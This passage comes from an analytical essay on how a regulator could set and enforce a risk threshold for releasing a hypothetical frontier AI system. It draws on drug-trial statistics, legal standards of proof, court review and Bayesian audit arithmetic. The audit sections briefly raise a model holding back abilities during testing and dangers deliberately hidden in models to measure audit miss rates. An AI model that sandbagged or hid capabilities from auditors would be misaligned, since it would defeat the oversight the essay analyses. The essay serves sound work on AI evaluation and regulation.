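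A bigger difference is timing. Hand ruled after the barge had sunk, when a court could still make the owner pay for the flour. Few developers could pay $100 billion in damages, and damages can't reverse deaths, so the regulator has to apply the rule in advance, when P is a forecast. Hand admitted two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, that the statistics needed to estimate the probability are never available.

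### A different standard for each disease

Drug regulators traditionally design trials so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. The corresponding figure in an audit is the miss probability. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit for drug trials that would minimise expected harm to patients.

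In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) imagine a trial that gives half its participants a new drug and the other half a placebo or the existing treatment. They assume that the drug is equally likely to work modestly or to do nothing and have side effects. Approving a useless drug harms each patient by 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Rejecting a good drug harms each patient by the severity of the untreated disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer on the same scale. The trial itself also causes harm, because some participants take a useless drug and each extra participant delays a good one for everybody else. For 25 leading causes of death, Montazerhodjat and Lo found the trial size and pass mark that minimized the total expected harm.

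The best false-positive rate was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.2% for prostate cancer. Isakov and colleagues' final figures are ranges, 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. So the usual 2.5% is much too strict for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lax for some milder ones. The best trial for pancreatic cancer is also smaller, with 1,027 patients in each group compared with 2,414 for prostate cancer, because patients who are about to die lose more by waiting.

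These are error rates for a trial, so they cannot be compared directly with M's 0.1%, which is a probability of harm given all the evidence. But the same severities can be used in the threshold formula, with the disease as B and the side effects as L. A regulator should then approve a drug for pancreatic cancer unless it is more than 91% likely to be useless, and a drug for prostate cancer unless it is more than about 42% likely to be useless. These thresholds are much higher than M's because a useless cancer drug does limited harm to people who are already in danger, whereas a dangerous M could do a thousand times more harm than a safe M would do good.

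The best error rate also depends heavily on the starting probability. When Montazerhodjat and Lo raised the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60%, the best error rate rose from 27.9% to 51.2%. The FDA can base its starting probability on earlier trials and on what it knows about similar drugs, but M's regulator has much less evidence to base one on.

### Losses without a limit

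If L has no upper limit, the threshold is zero and the regulator can never clear anything. Putting a price on the worst case does not help much. At $10 million a life, near the value American agencies use when they assess safety rules, the loss from eight billion deaths is $80 quadrillion. With B at $100 million, the threshold would be about one in 800 million. No existing test could show that the probability of harm is that low, and the $80 quadrillion leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born.

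A small chance of a much worse outcome can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose that 99 of every 100 dangerous systems would do $100 billion in harm and one would do $100 trillion. The average loss is about $1.1 trillion, and M's threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.009%. The regulator should therefore use the average over all the ways M could go wrong, and it may have to spend most of its effort on the least likely of them. A sensible alternative is to leave extinction and similar outcomes out of the average and set a separate, fixed limit on their probability, since nobody can say what gain would justify them.

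Nobody can recall published weights, so L is larger for them than for a hosted release. A threshold that suits a hosted release is therefore too lax for published weights.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A patient with pancreatic cancer who takes a doubtful drug bears the risk and would also get the benefit. M's benefits would go mainly to its users and its developer's shareholders, while the victims of an attack on a hospital network might live in a country where hardly anyone uses M.

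Regulators in other fields have partly corrected for this. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. They also mention the consent of the people affected as a reason to accept a risk, but the developer of a system with worldwide effects cannot get everyone's consent. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that the FDA take advice from a board of patients, doctors, companies and others on how serious each error is, but make the decision itself. A board for AI would need members who gain nothing from the system, because they have the least reason to understate L.

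### Rivals who may release anyway

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will release an equally capable system next week, whatever the regulator does about M. As M's developer will argue, holding M back then prevents only a fifth of the expected harm. But it also withholds only a fifth of the expected benefit, because the public would probably get the same benefit from the rival. Both sides of the inequality shrink by the same fraction, so the threshold stays at 0.1%. M's 5% already excludes harm that would have happened anyway, so the regulator also has to exclude benefits that the public would have received anyway.

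As an exception, clearing M could reduce the total harm if the rival were more careless than M's developer and M would win over the rival's customers. But a regulator should be slow to accept this argument from an applicant, since every developer can make it about every other. Koessler and colleagues warn that if estimates include systems expected from competitors, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

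Companies also measure added risk from different starting points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that some compare a new system with human performance, and others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. A regulator that compares each system only with the last one could clear a long series of slightly riskier systems without noticing how far the total risk had risen. If a hundred systems each had just under a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the chance of at least one such disaster would be nearly 10%.

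### When nobody knows p

Estimates of p for frontier AI are poor. There have been few past incidents, and Koessler and colleagues point out that nobody understands well how these systems fail. They add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

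When experts disagree, a single outlier can largely determine the formula's result. Suppose nine out of ten experts put the chance of harm from M at 0.01% and the tenth puts it at 10%. The average is about 1%, ten times the threshold, although nine of the ten think M is comfortably safe. Expected harm depends on the average, so the ruling depends on how much weight the regulator gives the tenth expert. Ignoring that expert because the others agree would be a mistake if all nine relied on the same tests.

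Some specialists prefer not to use this kind of calculation. Ziosi and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, particularly when some harms are hard to measure. They describe an alternative used in climate and disaster planning called robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. Reliability engineers also seldom multiply safety risks by a sum of money. According to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that warns of AI catastrophe, they usually sort such risks into categories, and a company may cap what it will spend on each.

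These are good reasons to distrust a narrow pass but weaker reasons to abandon the formula, because a regulator with a list of plausible futures still has to decide how bad an outcome to tolerate and in how many of them. The uncertainty hardly matters for M before any audit, since M would fail even if the 5% were ten times too high.

### Precaution and the cost of delay

The precautionary reply is that the stakes are too high for such fine calculation. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post, collects numerical limits from many fields and concludes that abundant caution matters more than well-calibrated estimates of catastrophe. One of its examples is Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper with a one-in-sixteen chance of collapse each year, which nobody thought acceptable. M's 5% is not much lower. The post also raises the concern that asking for numbers will produce fake low probabilities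 backed by clever experiments, which is a reasonable worry about any developer that writes its own risk estimate.

The opposite reply is that delay also causes deaths. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market foundation FEE, uses the work of Montazerhodjat and Lo to argue that patients die because the FDA is too cautious. Delaying M could also cause deaths if M would help doctors or speed up medical research.

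The formula already includes those deaths in B. With M at 5%, clearing is better than holding back only if B exceeds about $5.3 billion. At $10 million a life, the delay would have to cause more than 500 deaths. A developer that can show this has a strong case, but a general claim that AI saves lives isn't enough, because B includes only the lives that M would save during the extra testing and that no system already on the market would save.

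The two camps disagree most over whether delay could itself be catastrophic. The forum post confidently claims that humanity faces no looming existential threat that only superintelligence could avert. If that is right, the worst result of waiting is a large but limited loss, and caution should usually win when the possible loss from proceeding has no limit. Someone who expects advanced AI to prevent the next great pandemic will see catastrophic losses from either choice, so precaution alone cannot decide between them.

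### Fixed limits in other industries

Many regulators publish one limit and apply it to every plant or aircraft. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation commonly define acceptable risk by weighing a technology's advantages against its harm. Koessler and colleagues, however, write that most regulators seem to have copied numbers from other industries or countries and few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The figures below come from Koessler and colleagues, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance for firms seeking approval of large aircraft, and a staff paper by the American nuclear regulator, the NRC.

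| Activity | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners, United States | Each system failure that would kill several people | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Nuclear plants, Britain | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Nuclear plants, United States | Prompt death of an average person nearby in a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk of death from other accidents |
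| Rocket launches, United States | Debris, toxic release and blast together | 1 in 10,000 per launch |
| Transport of dangerous substances, Britain | An accident with 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable; 1 in a million acceptable |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | An accident with 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion a year unacceptable; 1 in 100 billion acceptable |

Limits on the risk to one person would barely restrain M. At $10 million a life, M's $100 billion in harm is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. A 5% chance of that, spread over eight billion people, gives each of them about a one-in-16-million chance of dying, well within the range British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. Limits on accidents that kill many people at once are stricter. British regulators call a 0.01% chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths unacceptable. Even the 0.1% chance that the formula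 allows M is ten times that, for harm equivalent to ten times as many deaths.

Aviation's limit is also much stricter than the formula's. Suppose that an hour's flight is worth $20,000 to the passengers and that a crash costs $2 billion. Under the formula, a crash about once in 100,000 hours would be acceptable, whereas the FAA's target for each catastrophic failure is 10,000 times lower. Part of the gap exists because an airliner has many systems that could fail. The rest makes sense because engineers can add safety for much less than the flight is worth. British law similarly requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so a firm must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The threshold probability determines only whether releasing a system is better than holding it back. If a cheap filter would halve M's risk,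 the regulator should require it even if M already meets the threshold.

A regulator that publishes a limit needs to state which hazards and what period it covers. American rocket regulators once allowed 30 in a million for each of the three hazards in the table and later replaced this with a single limit of about the same total. If a regulator applied M's 0.1% separately to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it could accept a total risk of nearly 0.3%. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a twelve-month period would fit a company's business cycle but might miss a biological weapon that takes years to develop. M's 5% has no time limit, so it includes slow harms.

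These industries also rely less on the numbers than they seem to. The FAA treats its figures as guidelines and generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so it looks at how rigorously the manufacturer developed them. The nuclear objectives in the NRC paper were a policy statement, not a regulation, though they influenced later rules.

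### Limits for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies should set a limit on risk and use it to choose capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Decisions would rest mainly on the capability thresholds, because testers can measure what a model does more reliably than they can forecast a disaster. Koessler and colleagues saw regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the risk limit. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

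Companies adopted the capability thresholds and mostly left out the risk limit. Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that capability thresholds were still the usual test of acceptable risk, and that these thresholds often left out factors outside the model, such as the number of attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework zero on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. The framework's triggers, called Critical Capability Levels, refer to a heightened risk of "severe harm" without defining it. A regulator could not tell from this whether the developer would accept M at 5%, at 0.1% or at neither.

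A meeting at the AI Action Summit in Paris discussed the same subject. An account of it on the OECD's website, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warns against the analogy with nuclear power and aviation, whose precise probabilities would be hard to match in AI. That is a fair objection to precise limits, but a regulator could still use a rough one, such as 0.1%, to reject a system whose developer can honestly promise only 1%.

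If exceeding the limit has consequences, developers have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the forecast among different assessors so that none could determine the total alone. For a biological attack, one would estimate the chance that the attacker finds a workable idea, another the chance that the attacker gets the materials, and others the chances of growing, preparing and releasing the pathogen. But if all five were optimistic enough to estimate 25% instead of 40%, the total would fall from about 1% to about 0.1%, and M would go from ten times the limit to just under it.

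## Deciding who must prove what, and how firmly

A regulator cannot apply a threshold of 0.1% until a statute says who must show whether M is above or below it. The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence is insufficient. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for that party to win. A legislature must also choose exactly what that party has to prove, and for M that choice matters most.

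### When the evidence is thin

The US Department of Labor used to award black lung benefits to coal miners when the evidence for and against their claims was equally strong. The Supreme Court struck down this practice in 1994 in *Director v. Greenwich Collieries*, because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, puts the burden of proof on whoever asks for an order. Miners therefore had to present stronger evidence than the mine owner to win.

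An audit of M could easily end in a tie like this. Suppose an auditor spends two weeks trying to get M to help with a pathogen and fails, but suspects that M was holding back. On that evidence, M stays off the market if the developer carries the burden of proof, and goes on sale if the regulator does.

Lawyers distinguish this burden of persuasion from the burden of production, which *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) describes as how much evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default. Both burdens affect what evidence people gather. A developer that must prove safety has a reason to commission tests, but if the regulator must prove danger, the developer may prefer not to test because officials could use a bad result against it. The developer also has the model, the logs and the staff who built it, so a regulator that had to prove danger without a right of access would usually lose.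 The government knows more about who might misuse M, so a sensible statute could make the developer produce evidence of what M can do and the government produce evidence about likely attackers.

### The standards in use

| Standard | Where it applies in the United States | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | Most civil suits; formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act | Whoever asks for a ruling |
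| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital, under *Addington v. Texas* (1979) | The state |
| Substantial evidence of effectiveness | Drugs, under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | The drug company |
| Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | High-risk medical devices, under the 1976 device amendments | The manufacturer |
| Adequate protection of public health and safety | Nuclear plants, under the Atomic Energy Act | The applicant for a licence |
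| Reasonable certainty of no harm | Pesticide residues in food, under the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 | Whoever wants the residue allowed |
| Not arbitrary or capricious | Court review of most agency decisions, under the Administrative Procedure Act | Whoever challenges the agency |

Preponderance means a probability above 50%. Kaplow finds surprisingly little reasoning behind this figure. Courts usually assume that mistakes in favour of either side are equally bad, and he suspects that people settle on 50% because no other number stands out. Some lawyers loosely equate clear and convincing evidence with 75%. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would require clear and convincing evidence from anyone who sued a licensed auditor over a disaster. Victims would have to prove wilful misconduct, so an auditor that cleared M through carelessness would not be liable to them.

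**Drugs.** The statute defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. Because "investigations" is plural, the FDA traditionally expected two trials, but since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. Prasad and Makary made one trial the default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (February 2026). Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for biological products.

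They acknowledge that a second trial guards against chance results. If a company tests a useless substance, one trial will wrongly favour it 250 times in 10,000, while two trials will both do so only about 6 times. But a trial costs $30 million to $150 million, and they argue that modern biology gives other grounds for confidence. They add that two trials with a poor comparison group can mislead as easily as one. Practice had already changed. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Robert Kaplan (2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reported that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

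Under the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance issued in June, one trial is not enough by itself. A company can combine it with strong confirmatory evidence, usually controlled trials in a related disease or of a similar drug. Otherwise the trial must be highly persuasive, with a result that matters to patients, such as survival, and early-phase studies must support it. The statute has not changed, but according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's advisory, the draft may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial.

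The draft also ties the strength of evidence to how likely the FDA thought the drug was to work before the trial. Suppose a trial passes 90% of drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. If half of all candidates work, fewer than 3% of the drugs that pass are useless. If only one in twenty works, about 34% are useless, and requiring a second trial would cut that to about 1.4%. The FDA therefore warns that a single ordinary trial may be too weak if scientists do not understand the disease or how the drug acts on it. By the same reasoning, a single clean audit is weak evidence about M, because nobody has a good understanding of how frontier systems fail.

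Officials can apply the same written standard very differently. According to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*, Makary and Prasad insisted that uniQure run a new trial comparing its Huntington's disease gene therapy with sham surgery before seeking approval. Their successors decided that the existing data were enough for a review, and uniQure applied in September 2026.

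The "substantial evidence" standard concerns whether a drug works. For safety, the statute requires "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", and the FDA must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks. A requirement about methods suits M better than a count of trials, because an auditor can check whether the developer tried every known way of bringing out a hidden ability, even if nobody can say precisely how likely M is to have one.

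**Medical devices.** The FDA's standard for devices, reasonable assurance, is more flexible. It can be met with partly controlled studies and well-documented case histories as well as full trials, and one main trial is usually enough. Makers of most moderate-risk devices skip this step and instead show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A long series of nearly equivalent devices can end with one very different from the original, just as a series of slightly riskier AI systems can end with one much riskier than the first.

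**Nuclear plants.** Congress never defined "adequate protection," and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has avoided giving it a number. In a 2009 ruling on the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the commission refused to equate "reasonable assurance," the phrase its rules use, with 95% confidence or any other percentage. In practice, a plant offers adequate protection if it complies with the commission's detailed technical regulations. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. "Adequate protection" would mean very little for M because AI has no comparable technical rules.

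**Pesticides.** The Environmental Protection Agency starts with the highest dose that does no harm to laboratory animals. It typically divides that dose by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. The 1996 act adds another factor of ten to protect children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. A manufacturer that lacks evidence therefore faces a stricter limit, which it can relax by doing the research. Similarly, if audits put M's probability of harm at 0.02% but nobody had tried retraining it to remove its safeguards, a regulator could multiply the estimate by ten. M would fail at 0.2% until its developer ran that test.

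### Matching the standard to the stakes

In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan applied decision theory to the choice a jury makes. His formula appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, the notes for a philosophy class. Let P be the probability of guilt, Dg the cost of acquitting a guilty person and Di the cost of convicting an innocent one. The jury should convict if the expected cost of acquitting is greater:

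P × Dg > (1 − P) × Di, which gives P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di)

For M, acquitting the guilty corresponds to clearing a dangerous system, which costs $100 billion, and convicting the innocent corresponds to holding back a safe one, which costs $100 million. The first cost is 1,000 times the second, so the regulator should hold M back if P is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. This is the threshold formula in different notation.

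Kaplan's formula also shows what a legal standard implies about the relative costs of the two errors. A preponderance standard is right only if they cost the same. If a legislature made the regulator prove that harm from M was more likely than not, it would in effect be putting the cost of delaying a safe M at $100 billion. If it required clear and convincing evidence, and judges took that to mean a 75% probability, the implied cost would be $300 billion.

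Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that the probability of guilt required for a criminal conviction can never fall below one half. Any wrong verdict is unjust, but a wrong conviction is always worse because it also punishes someone who does not deserve it. If it is ten times as bad, the jury needs to be about 91% sure. He reaches this result by deliberately leaving out the crimes that a conviction would prevent, which makes sense if the purpose of a trial is to give people what they deserve. But the whole purpose of holding M back is to prevent future harm, and a delay is not a punishment, so his argument gives no reason for a 50% minimum here.

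In his classic paper *Trial by Mathematics*, Laurence Tribe argued that the usefulness of mathematical methods in court had been greatly exaggerated, and that they conflict too badly with other values for general use. His objection is much stronger for trying a person than for licensing a product. Kaplow points out that agencies already weigh harm against benefit when they license facilities or decide on zoning, as doctors do when they choose a treatment.

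Kaplow starts with lawsuits over past conduct, where the harm is already done and the standard of proof matters because it affects what other people do next. A lower standard deters more harmful acts but also discourages more useful ones, because people fear being wrongly held liable. The best standard balances these effects, and it has almost nothing to do with whether a particular defendant is more than 50% likely to be liable.

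Kaplow treats licensing separately, because a refusal prevents the act directly. If the regulator holds systems back on weaker evidence, it stops more dangerous systems and more safe ones. How much evidence it should require depends on how many of each kind apply, how well the evidence tells them apart, and what each error costs. Among 1,000 systems like M, the 50 dangerous ones would do $5 trillion in harm, while delaying the 950 safe ones would cost $95 billion. The harm is more than fifty times the cost of delay, so even slight evidence of danger should be enough to hold a system back. Kaplow's own example is a driving test, in which the examiner should be much surer of someone who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary driver.

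Kaplan and Kaplow largely agree about licences, but Kaplow adds that the prospect of a refusal also affects investment. Developers may make their systems safer to pass, or stop building useful ones. If the standard were so hard to meet that the developer never built M, the public would lose all of M's value, as it would under a permanent ban, rather than only the value lost during a delay. A regulator should therefore require evidence that developers can obtain.

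Kaplow also sees a reason to demand strong proof from the government, since officials may use the law against their opponents. He notes that civil proceedings against a company can serve this purpose almost as well as criminal ones. But nobody knows in advance which cases are abusive. A hostile official could easily meet a threshold of 0.1%, because some expert will put almost any frontier system above it. A legislature could keep the low threshold but require firm proof of the facts behind the estimate. An official who said that M could break into a power company's network would have to prove that M had done so in a test, and could then argue that even a small chance of a disaster was too high.

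### Proving harm or proving a risk

The table shows what would happen under different rules if everyone agreed on M's 5%. It uses 75% for clear and convincing evidence and 91% for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

| Who must prove what | Probability of harm that keeps M off the market | Result at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator: harm is more likely than not | Above 50% | M goes on sale |
| Regulator: harm, by clear and convincing evidence | 75% or more | M goes on sale |
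| Developer: safety is more likely than not | 50% or more | M goes on sale |
| Developer: safety, by clear and convincing evidence | Above 25% | M goes on sale |
| Developer: safety, beyond reasonable doubt | Above 9% | M goes on sale |
| Regulator: more likely than not, the risk is above 0.1% | Above 0.1% | M stays off the market |
| Developer: more likely than not, the risk is at most 0.1% | Above 0.1% | M stays off the market |

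Moving the burden of proof to the developer would not be enough to stop M. M is 95% likely to be safe, so its developer could prove safety beyond reasonable doubt and still expose the public to fifty times the tolerable risk. M would be stopped only if the developer had to prove that M's risk was tolerable.

A regulator who had to prove harm might lose even if an audit found a danger. Suppose the audit catches nine in ten dangerous systems and raises a false alarm on one in twenty safe ones. Among 1,000 systems like M, of which 50 are dangerous, it would report a danger in 45 of the dangerous systems and about 48 of the safe ones. If the audit reported a danger in M, M would therefore be about 49% likely to be dangerous, and the regulator would narrowly fail to show that danger was more likely than not.

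American courts have long let agencies act on risk. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol, reasoning that a smaller chance of a greater harm can also endanger the public. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that cut the permitted amount of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. According to the lead opinion, the agency had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk, but not that it would more likely than not kill anyone. The opinion suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, and that a one-in-a-billion chance clearly was not. M's threshold is also one in a thousand, but the judges meant the risk to each exposed person.

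The FRONTIER Act follows the same approach, because the Secretary of Commerce would have to show a material risk of catastrophe, not that a catastrophe would happen. The bill doesn't define its standard, "adequate evidence", but in federal purchasing rules for suspending a contractor, the term means enough information to support a reasonable belief. Barring a contractor for years requires a preponderance of the evidence. If a court applied the purchasing rules' definition of "adequate evidence", the Secretary could probably stop M. It is less clear how a court would read "material". An order against M would be upheld if the judge took the word to mean significant, as in the benzene case, but not if the judge took it to mean probable. Congress could settle this by specifying the required probability, or by stating that it falls as the possible harm rises.

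Proving a risk also raises a problem when experts disagree. Suppose the regulator must show that the risk is more likely than not above 0.1%. If nine experts think M is comfortably safe and one does not, a judge who counts experts will side with the nine, even if the average of all ten estimates is far above the threshold. A statute should therefore require proof of the regulator's overall estimate of the risk, so that a court cannot disregard a credible minority just because it is small.

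### What a court can check

When a company challenges an agency's decision under the arbitrariness standard, an American judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave reasons that connect it to the decision. The judge usually doesn't decide again whether the product is dangerous. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. A court could reject an order against M on similar grounds if the regulator had ignored a cheaper remedy, such as an extra filter, or left a rival with the same abilities on sale without explaining why.

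Judges defer most on questions of expert judgement. In another 1983 case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would not leak. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, holding that courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". An estimate of M's probability of harm is a prediction of that kind, so a court would probably accept 5%, and it might accept 0.05% just as readily. Judges can check more if the agency has committed itself to a method beforehand. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to apply any relevant methods the department had published before making a final finding. But the bill does not oblige the Secretary to publish any methods, so the Secretary could avoid this requirement by publishing none.

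Some evidence will be secret. After the president ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind-farm projects near a US Navy site, a federal appeals court held in 2014 that Ralls was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. A judge can read classified material in private, but then the company cannot point out mistakes in it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok on the public record alone, setting aside the classified evidence the government had filed. Relying only on public evidence protects the losing side from evidence it cannot answer, but it could also defeat a sound order if the only proof that M is dangerous came from an intelligence agency.

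British courts partly address the problem of secret evidence by appointing special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the evidence and argue for the excluded party but usually cannot discuss it with that party. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer all the information the Secretary relied on, with no stated exception for classified material, so the Secretary might have to choose between revealing a source and not using it. The public would see less, because the Secretary could redact a published order to protect trade secrets or national security, as long as the published version described and justified the redactions.

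For M, secrecy may be easier to handle than in an espionage case, because a second team can often repeat a test. If officials claimed that M had written a working cyberweapon, testers with security clearance could try to reproduce the result and report whether they succeeded, without revealing the method. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. A judge who didn't understand the test could still check whether the department had ordered one.

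None of this helps when a court cannot review the decision. The Cato Institute complains that the executive can now restrict a model without publishing its reasons or meeting a fixed threshold, leaving a company with nothing to challenge in court. It also reports that Emil Michael, a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, expects more export controls on companies that do not "cooperate". A company can still bring a constitutional claim, so the institute goes too far if it means that no lawsuit is possible. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review, so a judge would not normally ask whether a letter like the one about Fable was arbitrary.

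Courts are also much less likely to correct a regulator that does too little. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. M's developer could sue once an order stopping M was final, but the people M endangered would probably have no case if the Secretary left it on sale. A regulator that wanted to stay out of court would therefore have a reason to allow M.

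## Working out how much testing the threshold demands

Whoever carries the burden of proof, the evidence has to lower M's probability of harm from the stipulated 5% to 0.1%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the number of clean audits this takes.

### From a clean audit to a new probability

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that M is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe. Of 1,000 systems like M, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe, so M starts at odds of 50/950, or 0.0526. The odds at the threshold are 0.001, so clean audits have to cut M's odds by a factor of about 53.

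Each clean audit divides the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a clean result is if the system is safe than if it is dangerous:

odds after the audit = odds before the audit / likelihood ratio

If an audit misses a dangerous system 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 5, because safe systems always pass and dangerous ones pass one time in five. Of the 50 dangerous systems, on average 10 pass the first audit, 2 also pass the second and 0.4 pass all three, while all 950 safe systems pass every time. Two clean audits have a combined likelihood ratio of 25 and leave M at about 0.2%, still twice the threshold. Three have a combined ratio of 125 and bring M down to 0.04%. These figures assume that the audits' misses are independent, which is often untrue of AI audits.

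Real audits also raise false alarms, which make a clean result slightly less informative. If an audit reports a danger in 10% of safe systems, a safe M gets a clean result only 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 4.5, and three clean audits leave a 0.06% chance that M is dangerous instead of 0.04%. Three clean audits are still enough as long as the false alarm rate is below about 25%. False alarms mainly burden the developers of safe systems, since 27% of these systems would get at least one alarm over three audits.

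| Miss probability | Clean audits M needs if there are no false alarms | Clean audits M needs if 10% of safe systems get a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18 | 34 |
| 50% | 6 | 7 |
| 20% | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 |

The number of clean audits M needs depends much more on the miss probability than on the 5% starting probability. Starting at 50% would raise it from three to five. But nobody knows the miss probability of a real AI audit. An auditor could estimate it by examining models in which someone has deliberately hidden a danger. Ten such models would be too few, though. If the auditor found the danger in eight of them, the true miss probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and at 56% M would need seven clean audits. The estimate also might not apply to dangers that nobody yet knows how to plant.

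Suppose one audit reports a danger and the others are clean. With a 10% false alarm rate, an alarm is eight times more likely for a dangerous system than for a safe one, so it raises M from 5% to about 30%. Getting M below the threshold would then take five clean audits. A regulator can usually do better than collect more clean audits, because an alarm typically comes with a transcript or a working exploit that a second team can try to reproduce. If they succeed, no number of clean audits would justify clearing the system until the developer has fixed the problem.

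### Counting clean trials

An audit's miss probability depends partly on how many tasks the auditor runs. Suppose M would do something dangerous on a fraction p of its tasks, at random. The chance that n tasks in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn) and falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n clean tasks, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This limit is 0.3% after 1,000 clean tasks, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

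A test with 95% confidence has a 5% chance of missing the failure. If M failed once in a million tasks, three million trials would show no failures 5% of the time. Assuming a safe system never fails, a result with no failures therefore divides M's odds by 20 and lowers its probability to 0.26%. To get the factor of 53 from this test alone, the auditor needs about four million trials without a failure.

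The regulator has to base the limit on how people will use the system. Suppose M will perform a billion tasks while it is on the market. If a single failure would cause the $100 billion in harm, M's failure rate must be below one in a trillion to keep the total risk below 0.1%. Showing that would take three trillion trials without a failure, 3,000 times as many tasks as M would ever perform for its customers. If only one failure in a million led to the harm, because most people who got a dangerous answer would do nothing with it, a limit of one in a million would be enough.

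Cost matters too. If a computer runs and grades each trial for ten cents, three million trials cost $300,000. If a biologist has to read each answer for $50, the same trials cost $150 million, which is more than the $100 million the public would lose by waiting for M.

### Why testing cannot prove extreme reliability

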